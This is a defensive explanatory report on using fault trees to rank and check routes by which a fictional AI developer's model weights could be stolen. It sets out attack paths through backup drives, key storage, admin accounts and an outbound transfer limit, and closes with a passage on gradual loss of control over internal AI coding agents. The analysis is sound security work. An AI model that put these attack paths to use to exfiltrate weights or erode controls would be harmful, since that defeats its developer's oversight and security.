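The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a better test in its programme for protecting classified data with layers of commercial products. The programme used to require a different manufacturer for each layer, but now one manufacturer can supply two layers if it documents what the products have in common, including their cryptographic hardware, operating systems, cryptographic libraries and development teams. The products' code must also be significantly different, and the supply chain risk must be no greater than with two manufacturers.

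The NSA still accepts products from two different manufacturers as independent layers without this documentation, so one company with two separate products may have to provide more evidence of independence than two companies whose products share a library. The agency requires a supply chain assessment of each component, but assessing one product at a time could miss what the two share. A developer that follows the SL5 draft could ask both of its manufacturers the NSA's questions and compare the answers. The draft also calls for checks further up the supply chain, including on suppliers' own suppliers, which should help find shared parts.

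Some common causes originate with the developer. If the same Fernhill team configured both encryptors after signing in through the identity system, event i could defeat both, even if different vendors made them. Using two products also gives the team more to learn. NIST, the US standards agency whose security catalogue the draft builds on, warns that diversity adds complexity, which could lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations.

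A second supplier can also make other attacks easier. An attacker has to defeat both encryptors to read the traffic, but only has to disable one to cut the connection. Each supplier is also another possible source of hidden flaws, and Farooq and Zhu describe checking every component in a multi-vendor network as daunting. For confidentiality, adding a second supplier still seems worthwhile as long as the two devices really are separate.

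Even then, two encryptors may not be enough against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. If developers cannot secure long-distance connections, they would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across multiple sites.

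## Ranking attack paths without probabilities

Fernhill can't work on every attack path at once, so its managers want to know which ones to worry about first. With reliable probabilities, the analysts could calculate how likely each minimal cut set is and sort the list. Without them, they can still rank cut sets and events in several ways, each needing more assumptions than the last. To keep the arithmetic simple, they try each method on the original six events and leave out the identity system (i).

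### Counting events

The simplest method ranks cut sets by order, shortest first. Three of Fernhill's cut sets have two events each ({c, d}, {a, e} and {e, k}), and {a, b, d} comes last with three. This method needs only the list of cut sets. It is a sensible place to start because a thief with fewer steps usually has fewer chances to fail or be noticed.

But ranking by order treats all events as about equally hard. Suppose one theft takes three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and another takes a single step with a 1% chance. If the steps are independent, the three-step theft has a 12.5% chance of success, more than 12 times that of the one-step theft. Analysts can be sure a shorter set is at least as likely as a longer one only if the longer set contains it, and minimal cut sets never contain one another.

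Order also depends on how finely the analysts draw the tree. If they replaced "someone takes a backup medium" with "someone enters the backup building" AND "someone opens the safe", {a, e} would become a set of three events and fall in the ranking, even though nothing about the company had changed.

Comparing two sets that share an event is often easier. The sets {a, e} and {e, k} both include stealing a backup medium (e), so the analysts only have to compare the two ways of getting the key. If controlling an administrator's account (a) is easier than breaching the key-storage device (k), then {a, e} is the easier theft, however hard it is to steal the medium. An engineer who knows the systems may be able to make that comparison confidently without being able to assign a probability to any of the three events.

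### Structural importance

Structural importance ranks events instead of cut sets. An event's importance is the share of the other events' possible states in which the theft happens if that event occurs and doesn't happen otherwise. Fernhill's tree has six events, so the other five have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of states.

To find the structural importance of e, the theft of a backup medium, the analysts start from the formula T = d(ab + c) + e(a + k). Event e decides the outcome when the key is available, so that a + k is true, and no theft has already succeeded through the live systems, so that d(ab + c) is false. There are two cases to count:

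- **Event a occurs.** The key is then available whether or not k occurs. The live systems stay safe in five of the eight combinations of b, c and d: the four in which d does not occur, and the one in which d occurs without b or c. Since k can go either way, this gives 5 × 2 = 10 states.
- **Event a does not occur, but k does.** A theft from the live systems now needs both c and d, so three of the four combinations of those events are safe. Since b can go either way, this gives 3 × 2 = 6 states.

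Event e therefore decides the outcome in 16 of the 32 states, and its structural importance is 0.5. The same method gives the other values.

| Event | States in which it decides the outcome | Structural importance |
|---|---|---|
| e: backup medium | 16 | 0.5 |
| d: outbound limit | 12 | 0.375 |
| a: administrator's account | 8 | 0.25 |
| c: attacker's code | 8 | 0.25 |
| k: key-storage device | 6 | 0.1875 |
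| b: second approver | 2 | 0.0625 |

Events a, d and e each belong to two cut sets, so counting cut sets would rank them equally. Event a scores lower than the other two because an attacker can often avoid needing it by breaching the key-storage device or running code on the live systems. Nothing can replace e in a theft from the backup store. The second approver matters in only two states because b decides the outcome only when a and d have occurred and c and e have not.

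Counting every state equally amounts to assuming that each of the other events has a 50% chance of occurring, independently of the rest. There is no reason to believe this about Fernhill. If a and k each had only a 5% chance and the others stayed at 50%, the chance that e decides the outcome would fall from 0.5 to about 0.07, because an attacker who can rarely get the key has little use for a stolen drive. The chance that d decides the outcome would rise from 0.375 to about 0.48.

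The values also change if the analysts add detail. Suppose they divide k into two alternative ways of breaching the key-storage device. At least one occurs in three of their four combinations, so a breach now counts as more likely, and the importance of e rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. Structural importance is therefore most useful for comparing events in the same tree that are broken down in similar detail. It measures how much depends on an event because of the system's arrangement, regardless of how hard the event is to bring about, so e would still score 0.5 in the original tree if Fernhill's backup drives were almost impossible to steal.

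### The least capable attacker who could succeed

To account for the attacker, the analysts assign each event the lowest of RAND's operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5) that they think could cause it. They assign OC2 to a, OC3 to b, c and e, and OC4 to d and k. These levels are invented, as is the company.

A thief has to complete every event in a cut set, so the analysts rate each set by the attacker capability its hardest event requires. The thief can choose among the sets, so the rating for the whole tree is the lowest rating of any set.

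| Minimal cut set | Lowest class for each event | Attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| {a, e} | 2, 3 | OC3 |
| {c, d} | 3, 4 | OC4 |
| {e, k} | 3, 4 | OC4 |
| {a, b, d} | 2, 3, 4 | OC4 |

Fernhill's assumed adversary is OC4, so it could carry out all four thefts. There are many more crime syndicates and insiders, and they could also carry out {a, e}. Counting events would not have singled out {a, e}, because {c, d} and {e, k} also contain two events each.

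Fernhill could raise the tree's requirement to OC4 by putting either a or e beyond OC3's reach. Keeping out OC4 as well takes more work, because Fernhill must then put a whole prevention set, such as {d, e}, beyond OC4's reach.

The rule works because RAND defines each class as able to do everything the lower classes can. An attacker who can defeat the outbound limit can therefore also take over an administrator's account. Without this nesting, there might be no highest requirement. If one step needed an employee's access and another needed a codebreaker's skill, neither person could complete the theft alone, and neither would rank higher.

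RAND put insiders and criminal hackers together in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment, although the measures needed overlap only partly. A theft might have two steps rated OC3, one because an insider could do it and the other because a criminal gang could. In that case, neither attacker may be able to do both steps alone.

An attacker may also be able to afford each step but not all of them. An OC3 operation has up to $1 million and several months, so it could pay for any one of three $400,000 steps but not for all three. Every extra step also gives the defender another chance to notice. The rule therefore gives the lowest class that might succeed, and the real theft may need a more capable attacker. Underestimating the capability needed is safer for a defender than overestimating it, as long as the tree includes any shared causes that would make a theft easier.

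Adding up costs would deal with the budget problem, but adding them gate by gate can give the wrong total. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, give the example of an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. A single forged badge costs $100 and works at both. Choosing the cheapest option at each barrier gives a total of $110, but the cheapest attack is to use the badge, for $100. The $110 total would be right only if the intruder needed a new badge for each barrier.

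Fernhill's identity system is like the badge, since an attacker who compromises it gets both the account and the approval. Adding up costs gate by gate could miss this route if compromising the identity system cost more than compromising either the account or the approver alone. Ranking by attacker level avoids this problem because using the same OC3 step twice still requires only OC3.

Cost estimates are also less reliable for the most capable attackers. An analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a tool that runs code through a flaw in the Chrome browser. RAND points out that state agencies maintain such tools and reuse them many times, so one more attack costs them much less. A ranking based on the full price would make these attacks look less likely than they are.

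### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An analyst who can't defend a single probability may still be willing to give a range. Suppose Fernhill's team thinks the probability of a during 2027 is between 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability of e is between 0.05 and 0.2. If the two events are independent, the probability that both occur is between 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Independence is a strong assumption when one attacker may be trying to cause both events. Without it, the analysts can still use the general limits

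max(0, P(a) + P(e) − 1) ≤ P(a and e) ≤ min(P(a), P(e)).

Two events can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, which sets the upper limit. At the top of the ranges, this limit is 0.2, which would be the right figure if everyone who stole a drive also controlled an administrator's account. The lower limit is above zero only if the two probabilities add up to more than 1, because then the events must sometimes occur together. Here the probabilities add up to at most 0.6, so a and e might never occur together.

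The analysts may also be confident that neither event makes the other less likely, even if they don't know how closely the two are linked. The probability that both occur is then at least as high as it would be if the events were independent.

| Assumption about a and e | Probability that both occur |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.005 to 0.08 |
| Neither makes the other less likely | 0.005 to 0.2 |
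| No assumption | 0 to 0.2 |

Two cut sets can have a definite ranking even if their probability ranges overlap. Suppose the events are independent and the probability of k is between 0.01 and 0.05. The range for {e, k} is then 0.0005 to 0.01, which overlaps with the range for {a, e}. But e has the same probability in both sets. Since a has a probability of at least 0.1 and k of at most 0.05, {a, e} is at least twice as likely as {e, k}.

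This conclusion depends on independence too. If one break-in could reach both the backup drives and the key-storage device, k might occur almost every time e did, and {e, k} could be the more likely theft. Fernhill keeps the two in different buildings, so a single break-in reaching both is less of a concern.

Ranges are only useful if they are wide enough to contain the true value. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The experts differed greatly in how confident they were that they could judge their own uncertainty. The team also had language models act as experts, and the models gave narrower ranges than the humans, especially for more capable AI systems. Narrow ranges aren't necessarily accurate, which is a risk for a company that uses language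 models to fill in its fault tree.

### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's 2024 report scores each of its 38 attack vectors from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls scores of this kind "semi-quantitative" because they attach numbers to otherwise qualitative judgements. The UK's National Risk Register uses a similar approach to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks.

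A score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation by an attacker of that class would succeed. RAND gave its experts several conditions to keep in mind:

- **Success** means progress towards the weights, as in RAND's list of vectors. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions would not count.
- **The victim** is an average technology company with only widely available protections, equivalent to SL1. If an attack is aimed at a specific defence, such as secure hardware, the victim has that defence.
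- **The attacker** is whichever member of the class is best at this particular attack.
- **The likelihood** covers three things together: whether the victim has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the costs and risks.

The experts gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores, then discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Because some gave ranges or verbal comments, RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than mathematical averages. RAND disregarded opinions that conflicted with evidence, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done several times.

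The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary digital attacks, such as running unauthorised code or stealing credentials. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways of reaching data or networks. Opinions varied especially widely on side-channel attacks, which use indirect signals such as a device's emissions, and on whether attackers have a large supply of software flaws unknown to the vendor. For attacks specific to AI, most experts agreed that nobody could be very certain.

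Experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least settled for the attackers that worry Fernhill most. The table doesn't show whether most experts supported a score of 3 or whether it falls halfway between opposing camps, so an analyst who uses the scores should note beside each event which areas were disputed.

Multiplying the scores in a cut set, as one would multiply probabilities, gives a meaningless result. If every step scored 3, a theft with two steps would get 9 and one with three steps would get 27, so adding an obstacle would make the theft look more feasible.

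Rescaling the scores to numbers below 1 would fix that problem but not the others. A five-point scale puts steps in order, but the distances between its points may be unequal. Suppose that scores of 2, 3 and 5 stood for success rates of 5%, 30% and 90%. Multiplying the scores would rank a pair of steps scoring 2 and 5 (product 10) above a pair scoring 3 each (product 9). But if the steps are independent, the first pair would succeed together only 4.5% of the time, and the second pair 9% of the time.

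Multiplying the scores for two successive steps could also count the earlier step twice, because RAND's definition of whether an attacker can exploit a weakness already includes the ability to carry out any attacks that have to come first. And the two scores might be for different attackers, if an insider is best at one step and a criminal gang at the other.

Replacing numerical probabilities with ratings such as "low" and "medium" doesn't help much. According to *Threat Modeling for Optimal Enterprise Protections Against Known Cybersecurity Threats*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox warned that such ratings can be "worse than useless". They can correctly compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, and two people may interpret the same rating differently.

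Fernhill can still use RAND's scores as a starting point for its attacker levels. RAND treated a vector as feasible for a class if it scored above 1, and generally assigned the measures against that vector to the lowest security level where it was feasible. For each method that might cause an event, the analysts can look up the lowest class with a score above 1 and then adjust for their own defences. Fernhill's protections go beyond SL1, so an ordinary phishing attack that works on RAND's average company might fail at Fernhill. The score for penetrating secure hardware needs less adjustment, because RAND assumed that the victim had such hardware.

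A low score can also be misleading if there are many attackers, because RAND's scores cover one operation at a time.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

Risk analysts have argued for years about whether to estimate the probability that someone will attack. Much of the argument concerns terrorism. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. Experts estimated the probabilities of the terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use and which target to attack, much as they might estimate the probability of an earthquake or a reactor failure.

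In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review DHS had requested, a committee of the US National Research Council advised against using the department's assessment. It argued that terrorists watch a country's defences and adjust their plans, so the probability that they choose a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The committee still considered probability theory suited to describing uncertainty and saw no need for an alternative.

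*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five of the committee's members, uses the September 11 attacks to illustrate the problem. Experts asked beforehand would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another to aircraft as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. A small probability for one plot among thousands may still be correct, and the total across all the plots could be large. But it would be a mistake to dismiss each plot because its probability is small, since the terrorists are searching for the one that works best.

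Fernhill would have the same difficulty if it estimated the chance that a thief would choose the backup store. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises the common formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it does. The formula leaves out correlations between the three, which attackers create by choosing targets that are both valuable and poorly defended. Cox recommended that defenders work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choose the defence that does best against that response.

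Brown and Cox went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), arguing that an estimate can become wrong because the attacker learns it. Suppose a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. If the attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, the middle one becomes the most likely. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, and then any ranking would turn out to be right. An intruder already inside Fernhill's network could read Fernhill's fault tree and respond in either way.

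Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn other things that the defender doesn't know. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills one million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each. B seems the obvious choice for the attacker, so the defender might defend only against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance that B would fail, the attacker will switch to A. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from these figures.

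| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defend only B | Defend both partly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, for example, the attacker uses B 60% of the time, and it always works. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker tries A, which works 30% of the time. If the defender protects only B, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can keep expected deaths to 144,000 or fewer by defending both. Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defense this way, to limit the worst expected loss over all the probabilities that fit what the defender knows.

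Past data can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox imagine records in which attack A succeeded 46% of the time and attack B only 11%, although B was about twice as likely to succeed within each group of attackers. A's overall rate was higher because elite attackers had carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers nearly all of the B attacks. A defender who relied on the overall rates would protect against A. If that pushed both groups towards B, more attacks would succeed than before.

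Supporters of probability estimates argue that decisions need them anyway. DHS's 2008 reply to the committee included a note by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They agreed that attack probabilities are the hardest part to assess, because they require knowledge of terrorists' motives, intentions and capabilities. To account for terrorists adapting to defences, they proposed estimating the probabilities for the current defences and reassessing them whenever the defences change. They also argued that comparisons are easier than absolute figures. For example, many people would agree that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one, even if they couldn't say how likely either is.

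DHS also reported a poll of seven prominent risk and decision analysts. Five agreed that probabilistic methods are useful for analyzing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to use other methods alongside them. The poll is reasonable evidence that the field had not rejected probabilistic methods, but weaker evidence for the 2006 assessment itself, which the seven were not asked to judge and may not have known.

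Brown and Cox were criticising a 2010 paper in which Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues restated their view. Ezell answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples did not show that the critics' methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim. Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but Ezell's point about scale still matters to a company that has to analyse a real network. Reassessing the estimates after each change doesn't give analysts information that only the attacker has.

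Murray and colleagues, from the AI risk organisation SaferAI and several other institutions, have since made a new case for quantitative estimates. They built nine models of cyber attacks, each combining the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems available at the time increased the risk. They argue that publishing detailed figures lets experts see where they disagree, which is harder with ratings such as "high".

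They also advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. Their models start from threat intelligence and past cases, which are plentiful for crimes such as ransomware, but Fernhill had no confirmed public theft of frontier weights to start from. Still, their argument applies to rankings that seem to avoid numbers. A manager who always deals with the shortest cut sets first assumes that all events are about equally hard, and one who relies on structural importance gives each event a 50% chance. Writing these assumptions down would at least let others object to them.

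Fernhill can draw on both sides by treating a thief's choice of route separately from the chance that each step succeeds. Its analysts give a range for the chance that a step succeeds if attempted, and they can test some of these ranges, for example by measuring how often the outbound limit stops a trial transfer. They give no probabilities for the thief's choice of route, and assume that an OC4 attacker will find the easiest one. Even the success rates depend partly on the attacker, because a patient one can wait for a day when the chances are better, as Brown and Cox note. The drawback of this approach is that Fernhill may spend money defending a route that nobody would have tried.

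## What a missing branch does to the results

Fernhill could also make the opposite mistake and leave a real route undefended because nobody put it in the tree. The three undeveloped events mark gaps that the analysts know about. A gap that nobody has noticed is more dangerous, and its effect depends on what is missing.

### Three kinds of omission

Suppose a researcher copied Heron to a test machine last year and then forgot about it. Fernhill allows work on Heron on that machine, so the copy isn't itself a theft, but it never went into the inventory. The machine is on the office network, which the outbound limit doesn't cover. If m means that someone takes this copy, the correct formula is

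T = d(ab + c) + e(a + k) + m.

Each of the analysts' four minimal cut sets would still cause a theft, and {m} is a fifth. But all five prevention sets fail, since none of them includes m. Even if Fernhill had a perfect outbound limit and never lost a backup drive, a thief could still take Heron from the test machine. Each prevention set needs m added to rule out a theft, so {d, e} becomes {d, e, m}.

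Some missing routes do less damage. A prevention set still works if it includes at least one event from the missing cut set. If the test machine were behind the outbound limit, the missing cut set would be {d, m}. Then {d, e} and {a, d, k} would still protect Heron, because both keep the limit working, but the other three prevention sets would not.

A missing route can distort rankings too. With the test machine outside the limit, m determines the outcome in 28 of the 64 combinations of the other six events, so its structural importance is about 0.44. The backup medium (e), which had ranked first at 0.5, drops to 0.25. And if an OC2 attacker could take the forgotten copy, Heron would be within reach of OC2, however much Fernhill spent on making {a, e} harder.

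Leaving out a condition that the thief must also meet has the opposite effect and makes the tree too pessimistic. Suppose the backups need a second key, which a separate team holds, and the analysts don't know this. If r means that someone gets the second key, the backup branch should be er(a + k) instead of e(a + k). The tree lists {a, e} and {e, k} as thefts, but neither is enough without r. All five prevention sets still work, since anything that blocks the easier theft also blocks the harder one. But Fernhill misses other prevention sets, such as {d, r}, and protecting one more key might be cheaper than guarding every backup drive.

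A missing common cause makes cut sets look longer than they are. Logically, it is another missing route, like {d, i} before the analysts added the identity system (i). It is harder to spot than a forgotten machine because both branches look complete. An analyst can list many ways to get an administrator's account and many ways to get a second approval without noticing that one event can provide both.

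| What the tree leaves out | Do the listed cut sets still cause a theft? | Do the listed prevention sets still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Another route | Yes, though a shorter set may exist | Only if they share an event with every missing cut set |
| A condition the thief must also meet | Not necessarily | Yes, though cheaper ones may exist |
| A common cause | Yes, but the thief may need fewer events | Only if they share an event with every missing cut set |

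A real tree probably has omissions of more than one kind, so the analysts need to check both lists. Cut sets are easier to check because the analysts can test each one separately. For {a, e}, Fernhill can lend a trusted tester an administrator's account and a backup drive and see whether the tester obtains readable weights. If so, this path exists, whatever the tree omits.

Every prevention set assumes that the listed paths are the only ones, and no such test can show that they are. Managers can therefore be much more confident that an attacker with an account and a backup drive can steal Heron than that nobody can steal it if the limit holds and the drives stay in place.

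### How well people notice gaps

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people judge an incomplete fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of college students saw the full tree, and two other groups each saw a version missing three of the named branches. Every group got a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures had each cause.

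Students who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share to "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for the students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average.

| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
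| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students should have moved 39 percentage points to "other", but they moved about six. Most of the rest went to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study had the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. A manager who sees an incomplete fault tree for weight theft might likewise overestimate the importance of the listed routes and underestimate the overall risk.

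Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics adjusted their estimates by about 16 of the 38 points they should have, a much larger share than the students who saw the same pruned tree. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

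The effect may arise because causes left off the tree don't come to mind, because people stretch a visible branch to cover a missing one, or because they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested explanations of all three kinds and regarded the first as the broadest threat. If they are right, warning managers that a tree is incomplete won't help much unless someone also gives them examples of what might be missing.

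The car experiment has two limits as evidence about Fernhill. It compared one group's estimates with another's instead of with repair records, so it shows that the answers were inconsistent but not which were accurate. The participants also judged a tree that someone else had drawn.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2013) looked at people doing their own analysis with STRIDE, a technique named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized rights). The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, notes which of the six apply to each part, and then looks for specific threats in a catalogue of 12 threat trees.

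Over three years, 57 master's students in 14 teams used STRIDE to analyse a newspaper's digital publishing system. In the first two years, teams on average found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and missed 39. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that the team found, averaged 0.36. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that had login and access controls, and precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31.

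One team overlooked two threats and another overlooked 52. Teams that spent more hours on the task did not find more threats. In the first two years, the students rated every step as easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training than Microsoft's practitioners, who typically received two hours at most. But the recall figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted misses against the catalogue the teams had, so a threat that was not in the catalogue could not count as missed. High precision and low recall together suggest that managers can usually trust an item on a list of threats but shouldn't assume that the list is complete.

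The choice of method may affect how many threats people find. In 2009 Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe what a system does for its users and how someone could abuse each function. Scandariato and colleagues write that the experiment had 63 students and suggested that people identify more threats with attack trees, but that it did not assess whether the threats were correct. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports the same advantage for attack trees among practitioners at their workplaces. Misuse cases tended to reveal threats from earlier stages of development, so a team that used only attack trees might find more threats overall but miss some of those earlier threats.

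### Adding an "other" event

Fernhill can acknowledge the problem in the tree by adding an event u, "a copy gets out by a route that is not in this tree", under the top gate. Then {u} is a minimal cut set, and every prevention set has to include u. Nobody can reliably prevent an event without knowing what it is, so the tree no longer shows a way to get complete protection. This is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone choose between defences.

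Giving u a probability would not help much either. The car tree had an "other" branch, and people rated it far too unlikely. Even large professional studies have had trouble with this kind of uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1978 official review that concluded with certainty that the error ranges in the *Reactor Safety Study* were too narrow, but could not say by how much.

"Other" events are more useful lower in the tree. Let v mean that someone gets readable weights from the live systems in a way the analysts haven't listed, and let w mean the same for the backup key. The formula becomes

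T = d(ab + c + v) + e(a + k + w),

and the prevention sets are {d, e}, {a, d, k, w}, {a, c, e, v}, {b, c, e, v} and {a, c, k, v, w}. Only {d, e} contains no unknown event. It protects the listed places even if the analysts have overlooked some way of reading the weights or getting the key, whereas the other four sets work only if those lists of methods are complete.

The set {d, e} depends on different lists. It fails if the inventory omits a copy, as with the test machine, or if a copy can leave the live systems without crossing the outbound limit. If Fernhill plans to rely on {d, e}, its analysts should spend most of their search on forgotten copies and routes that bypass the limit.

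### Catalogues, attack exercises and past failures

Checking the tree against a catalogue may still leave branches missing. The STRIDE teams had a catalogue and missed almost two-thirds of the threats. Scandariato and colleagues found that the teams seemed overwhelmed by the catalogue's size. A full analysis would have had to consider 214 threats on average, counting each threat once for every part of the system it applied to. At the teams' average pace, one analyst would have needed up to seven working days for the smallest diagram and 26 for the largest.

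Fernhill can make the check more reliable by going through a catalogue entry by entry and noting either the matching event in the tree or the reason for leaving the entry out. RAND's list would take the least time because it has only 38 vectors. One entry covers less secure extra copies of the weights, which should prompt someone to ask whether Fernhill has any. Someone would still have to search to find the copy on the test machine.

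Agreement among catalogues is also weaker evidence of completeness than it looks. RAND consulted MITRE's two catalogues, so the three lists did not come from independent searches, and the same method could be missing from all of them. States probably also have methods that no public list contains.

A red team, a group that the company asks to attack it, can find routes that analysts working on paper would miss. If the team gets a copy of a harmless test file even once by a route that isn't in the tree, the tree is missing a branch. An unsuccessful exercise is much weaker evidence that the tree is complete, because red teams usually have a few weeks and can't threaten employees' families, while an OC4 operation has a year and may be willing to make such threats. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating risk models with the results of such exercises and with real incidents.

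Weight theft has few incidents to learn from, but Slovic and colleagues list failures in other industries that show what experts tend to leave out. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also made people feel safe enough to build on flood plains, so average yearly flood damage rose.

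The flood example may be the most useful for Fernhill because it shows how a defence can create a new route. If a strict outbound limit makes sending files between buildings slow, researchers may start carrying them on drives or keeping spare copies where they work. An analyst who drew the limit only as an obstacle to thieves would miss those drives and copies. The forgotten copy on the test machine might have come about this way.

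### Estimating what two teams have missed

Using separate teams should help if they overlook different threats. Scandariato and colleagues examined the two categories with the most misses and found no particular threat that the teams kept forgetting. If each team finds 36% of threats and the misses are independent, two teams together would find 59% and five would find 89%.

The overlap between two teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

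Suppose one team lists 24 routes to Heron and another team, working separately, lists 20, with 12 routes on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all the routes that exist, its 20 routes imply a total of

24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

Together the teams found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different routes, so about eight would be missing from both lists.

The estimate relies on the assumption that a route the first team found is no easier for the second team to find than any other route. This is unlikely, because some routes are obvious and others are obscure. Suppose there are 60 routes, half of them obvious. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each obvious route and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team lists 27 routes, with 19.5 on both lists, and the estimate is 27 × 27 / 19.5, or about 37. The teams would think they had missed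 about three routes when they had missed more than 25.

Blind spots that the teams share do the most harm. If both teams start from the same inventory and it omits the copy on the test machine, neither can find that copy, and the overlap between their lists won't reveal the omission. Fernhill could reduce this problem by having the second team make its own inventory and by including people with different backgrounds, such as physical security. It could also ask one team to use attack trees and the other to use misuse cases.

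Other errors make the estimate too high. If the teams divide the work, with one looking mainly at networks and the other at buildings, their lists will overlap little even if together they miss almost nothing. Two teams may also describe the same route so differently that nobody recognises the match. Overlooking three of the 12 matches in the first example would raise the estimate from 40 to 53. If the teams worked separately and someone matched their lists carefully, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It gives good reason to keep looking if it implies that many routes are missing, but a low estimate is not a good reason to stop.

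### Harm without a failed component

Some safety engineers, most famously Nancy Leveson, have a more basic objection to fault trees, because a system can cause harm even when none of its parts has failed. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) set fault trees aside when they studied how a company could lose control of AI coding agents it uses internally, arguing that fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts and so miss dangers that arise from how the parts interact. They add that the method assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control might not have.

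Fernhill could have this problem with its outbound limit. Suppose researchers often need to send large files to the cloud partner, and each time the limit's administrators grant a small exception. After a year, the exceptions together are large enough to let a compressed copy of Heron out. The equipment works as configured, and every exception had a good reason.

Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which several safeguards weaken together as exceptions accumulate, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and reviewers have a growing amount of work to check. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all. At Fernhill, pressure to work faster could weaken both the outbound limit (d) and the second approver's checks (b), which would make it a common cause of two events in {a, b, d}.

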